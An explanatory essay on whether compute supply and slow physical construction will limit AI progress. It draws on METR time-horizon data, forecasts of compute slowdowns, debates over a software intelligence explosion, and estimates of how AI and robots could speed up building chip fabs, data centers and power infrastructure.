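Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so inventing better models depends partly on construction. That dependence may weaken as AI does more of the research. Anthropic seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, largely because AI helps with the work, but its compute has also been growing quickly. AI has done much less to speed up construction, where most of the waiting is for machines, materials and permission.

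### A forecast in which compute sets the pace

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times human experts on a set of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which it succeeds on half its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check.

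From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. Two months after Edelman and Ho predicted that compute growth would slow, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how a slowdown would affect the time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's methods, so doubling the efficiency is worth as much as doubling the training compute. The lab improves its methods by running experiments:

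dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute used for experiments. λ sets how much extra compute helps, and β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of the equation because compute may well be the main limit on progress, and because omitting them keeps the mathematics simple. They acknowledge that this choice rules out rapid progress from software alone.

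If experiment compute grows steadily, the methods eventually improve at λ/β times that rate, and the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute growth falls from 3.3-fold a year to 1.8-fold, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models share their methods but differ in training compute. Ten times the compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. The trend was similar in both families, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. Two families are a small sample, and the researchers don't treat the result as decisive.

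The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. In this projection, compute growth slows from about 2028, and models reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is about seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

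### How 2026 compares with the forecast

Time horizons have grown much faster than either version of the forecast. METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling every 3.6 months.

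If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5 onward, it would have reached only about 10 hours by November 2026 and a 40-hour week around the start of 2028. The compute slowdown would have delayed the 40-hour mark by about two years. If the current pace continues, models will reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

The 80% milestone is further away. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in early 2028, about when the slowdown is due. On these numbers, the seven-year delay would mostly disappear.

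The 2026 results cast doubt on the fixed link between compute and time horizons, though they can't show whether a compute slowdown would hurt, because it hasn't happened. A doubling time of 3.6 months is roughly tenfold growth a year, so the model would need compute to grow tenfold a year too. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing threefold a year, or about 4.5-fold in computing power after allowing for better chips. Under the model, that would shorten the doubling time only to between five and six months.

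A change in training methods probably explains some of the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up to the reasoning models of 2024. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can check. Gains from a new method could fade. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* described one scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of the year, but it had not done so by November.

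Progress also looks slower on work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google collected on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

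Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or a year and a half at the benchmarks' current pace. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly. AI might therefore not be able to do month-long research projects until after 2028, by which time a compute slowdown could delay it further.

### Can more thinking replace compute?

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of the model that includes researchers. It uses an estimate that labor accounts for about two-thirds of the input to better methods at OpenAI and experiment compute for one-third. In this version, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because they assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year.

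AI systems that do research could increase research labor much faster than hiring can. With the same numbers, research labor would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to cancel out a halving of compute growth. Whether extra labor could make up for slower compute growth depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, considers this question. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Skeptics argue that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, so a lab with a fixed number of chips will hit a limit however many AI researchers it adds.

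Economists have a standard formula for this kind of limit, originally for factories that combine workers and machines:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labor, and both start at 1. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is zero, adding labor always speeds up progress, but when ρ is negative, fixed compute limits how fast progress can go. The table shows what the formula gives when labor grows and compute stays fixed.

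| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times as fast | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end quickly. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited compute would hardly slow the early stages.

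One of its reasons is that labs can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a lab makes its algorithms twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. Skilled AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and learn more from small ones. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of these savings, so estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck. Those estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labor to machines changed about twofold, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold change.

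Forethought adds that smarter researchers help more than extra ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best. Forethought also argues that a lab needs only one way to improve AI without large experiments.

The skeptics' best reply is that small experiments don't show what works in a frontier model. Forethought answers that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade, so researchers can run fewer experiments near frontier scale, yet algorithms have kept improving.

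However, that improvement may have depended on bigger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains credited to algorithms may come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as runs grow. If so, freezing hardware would also slow software progress. Estimates of software progress are also uncertain, and Epoch AI says that relaxing some assumptions could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten.

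In what it called a rough research note, Forethought gave a 10% to 40% chance that AI would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, and said it might change its mind. Ho and Whitfill (2025) write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree wildly about whether such a feedback loop, with AI speeding up AI research, is possible.

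Today's evidence can't settle the matter, because the two sides' predictions differ clearly only once labor has grown a hundredfold or more. In the table, ten times the labor makes progress 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast for any value of ρ from −0.4 to 0.

### Anthropic's faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look inside a leading lab. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

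Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmark tasks have clear right answers, and Anthropic's newest models already get most of them right, which makes further progress hard to measure.

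Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The redactions matter most for compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR examined the supply of chips for experiments or what it found.

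To double overall progress, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast, according to Cotra's calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better methods and training compute, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

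New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. METR (2026) had guessed in July that a 3.5-fold speed-up of researchers would be enough to double progress, so these estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that these calculations leave out a likely increase in research compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37%. Counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

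This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, whose confidence is about the compute used to train models, while Tadepalli's point is about research compute as a whole. Tadepalli's account is plausible because Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, but the public can't check how much of it went to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, and regular figures would help settle the dispute.

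Even if METR's 80% is right, Anthropic achieved the speed-up while its stock of chips was growing quickly, and nobody has observed a leading lab making progress on fixed hardware. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects faster researchers to increase demand for hardware, because a team that writes its tests in hours instead of days still has to wait for time on the cluster. A lab can get more cluster time by taking chips away from customers or renting them from other companies, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, but only until the spare chips run out.

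### Which parts of construction can AI shorten?

Chip design offers the clearest examples of AI saving time. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a program trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months. Google has since used it on several generations of its TPU chips, though other researchers dispute that it beats existing design software. In 2024 TSMC began using Nvidia software that speeds up the calculations for the patterned masks used to make chips. Most of the speedup comes from running the calculations on graphics processors instead of ordinary ones, and AI adds to it.

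AI can also get more computing out of existing data centers. Google said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to assign jobs to machines and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. For a company with 5 gigawatts of data centers, the same gain would be 35 megawatts it doesn't have to build.

There is less evidence on permits and grid studies. PJM announced in April 2025 that it would work with Google on software to help process connection requests. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that drafts engineering and safety documents for nuclear license applications. Neither announcement gave a measured time saving. The power company AES said in 2024 that its robot could install solar panels in half the usual time. Installing panels is an easy case for automation because workers repeat the same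 task thousands of times on open ground.

How much AI can help depends on what each step is waiting for.

| Project | Steps that wait mainly on thinking | Steps that wait on something else |
|---|---|---|
| New fab | Design, permit applications, finding the causes of faulty chips | Concrete, tool deliveries, the weeks or months each wafer takes to process |
| Data center | Layout, work schedules, analysis of test results | Foundations, switchgear, electricians |
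| Grid connection | Studies of power flows, checks of applications | Land rights, public hearings, new lines and substations |
| Gas plant | Air-quality modeling, site design | A slot at the turbine factory, cast blades |
| New reactor | Safety analysis, license documents | Review by the regulator, concrete, inspections |

By Exyte's figures, a new American fab takes 38 months to produce its first wafers, including about eight for design and permits. An 18-month yield ramp, the middle of TSMC's range, brings the total to 56 months. If AI eliminated the design and permit stage and halved the ramp, the fab would reach full output in 39 months, about 30% sooner. That assumption is generous, because officials would have to approve everything immediately.

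The yield ramp is the more promising half of that saving. AI could help engineers choose better changes and learn more from each batch of wafers, so they would need fewer batches, though each would take about as long as before.

In public reviews, AI can help a developer draft an application faster, but it can help opponents draft objections just as fast, and an agency that receives more documents may need longer to read them. A better application can avoid a second round of review, but it can't shorten a first round in which the law fixes the comment period or requires a hearing.

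### Robots that build factories

Larger savings would require AI to do physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a possible path in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by advising each one in real time through a phone camera. Next, robots replace the workers and build factories that make more robots. Finally, very small machines do the building, and they multiply even faster because small things are quicker to make.

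Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing people's work. It multiplies three guesses: workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive through better planning, and the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs. The first two come from the gap between average and top workers and firms today. For the estimate to hold, AI would have to close most of that gap nearly everywhere, which assumes the gap comes from skill and organization rather than better equipment or easier work.

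For the robot stage, Forethought estimates how long robots would take to double in number. American factories produce about half the value of their physical capital each year, so they would need about two years to reproduce themselves. Forethought expects skilled AI control to cut that to a year or less.

It also considers a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots takes longer and costs more, so this method also gives about a year. In its final summary, Forethought widens the estimate to a few years. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

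These figures rest on the strong assumptions that AI does nearly all the thinking and that robots match the best manual workers at every task. The calculation also ignores shortages of raw materials, and Forethought warns that a single type of equipment that doesn't get cheaper with experience could hold back the rest. In chipmaking, ASML's EUV machines are an obvious candidate. The factory average also covers everything from food to furniture. Forethought says determined builders can finish ambitious factories in under a year, but a leading-edge fab takes much longer.

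There are also few humanoid robots to start with. Forethought says that manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 so far. If that number doubled every year, there would be about 3 million after five years, fewer than the roughly 8 million people who work in American construction alone. The low end of Denain and Rivière's forecast for yearly robot output in 2030 is similar. Robots with wheels or fixed arms would add to the total, but few of those now in use could wire a substation.

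AI that directs human workers could matter sooner, because it needs only phones, cameras and better models. It would help inexperienced crews most. By explaining each step, it might give such a crew in Ohio or Arizona some of the advantage that Taiwan's fab builders get from practice. Electricians would still need licenses, which usually take four or five years of training in the United States.
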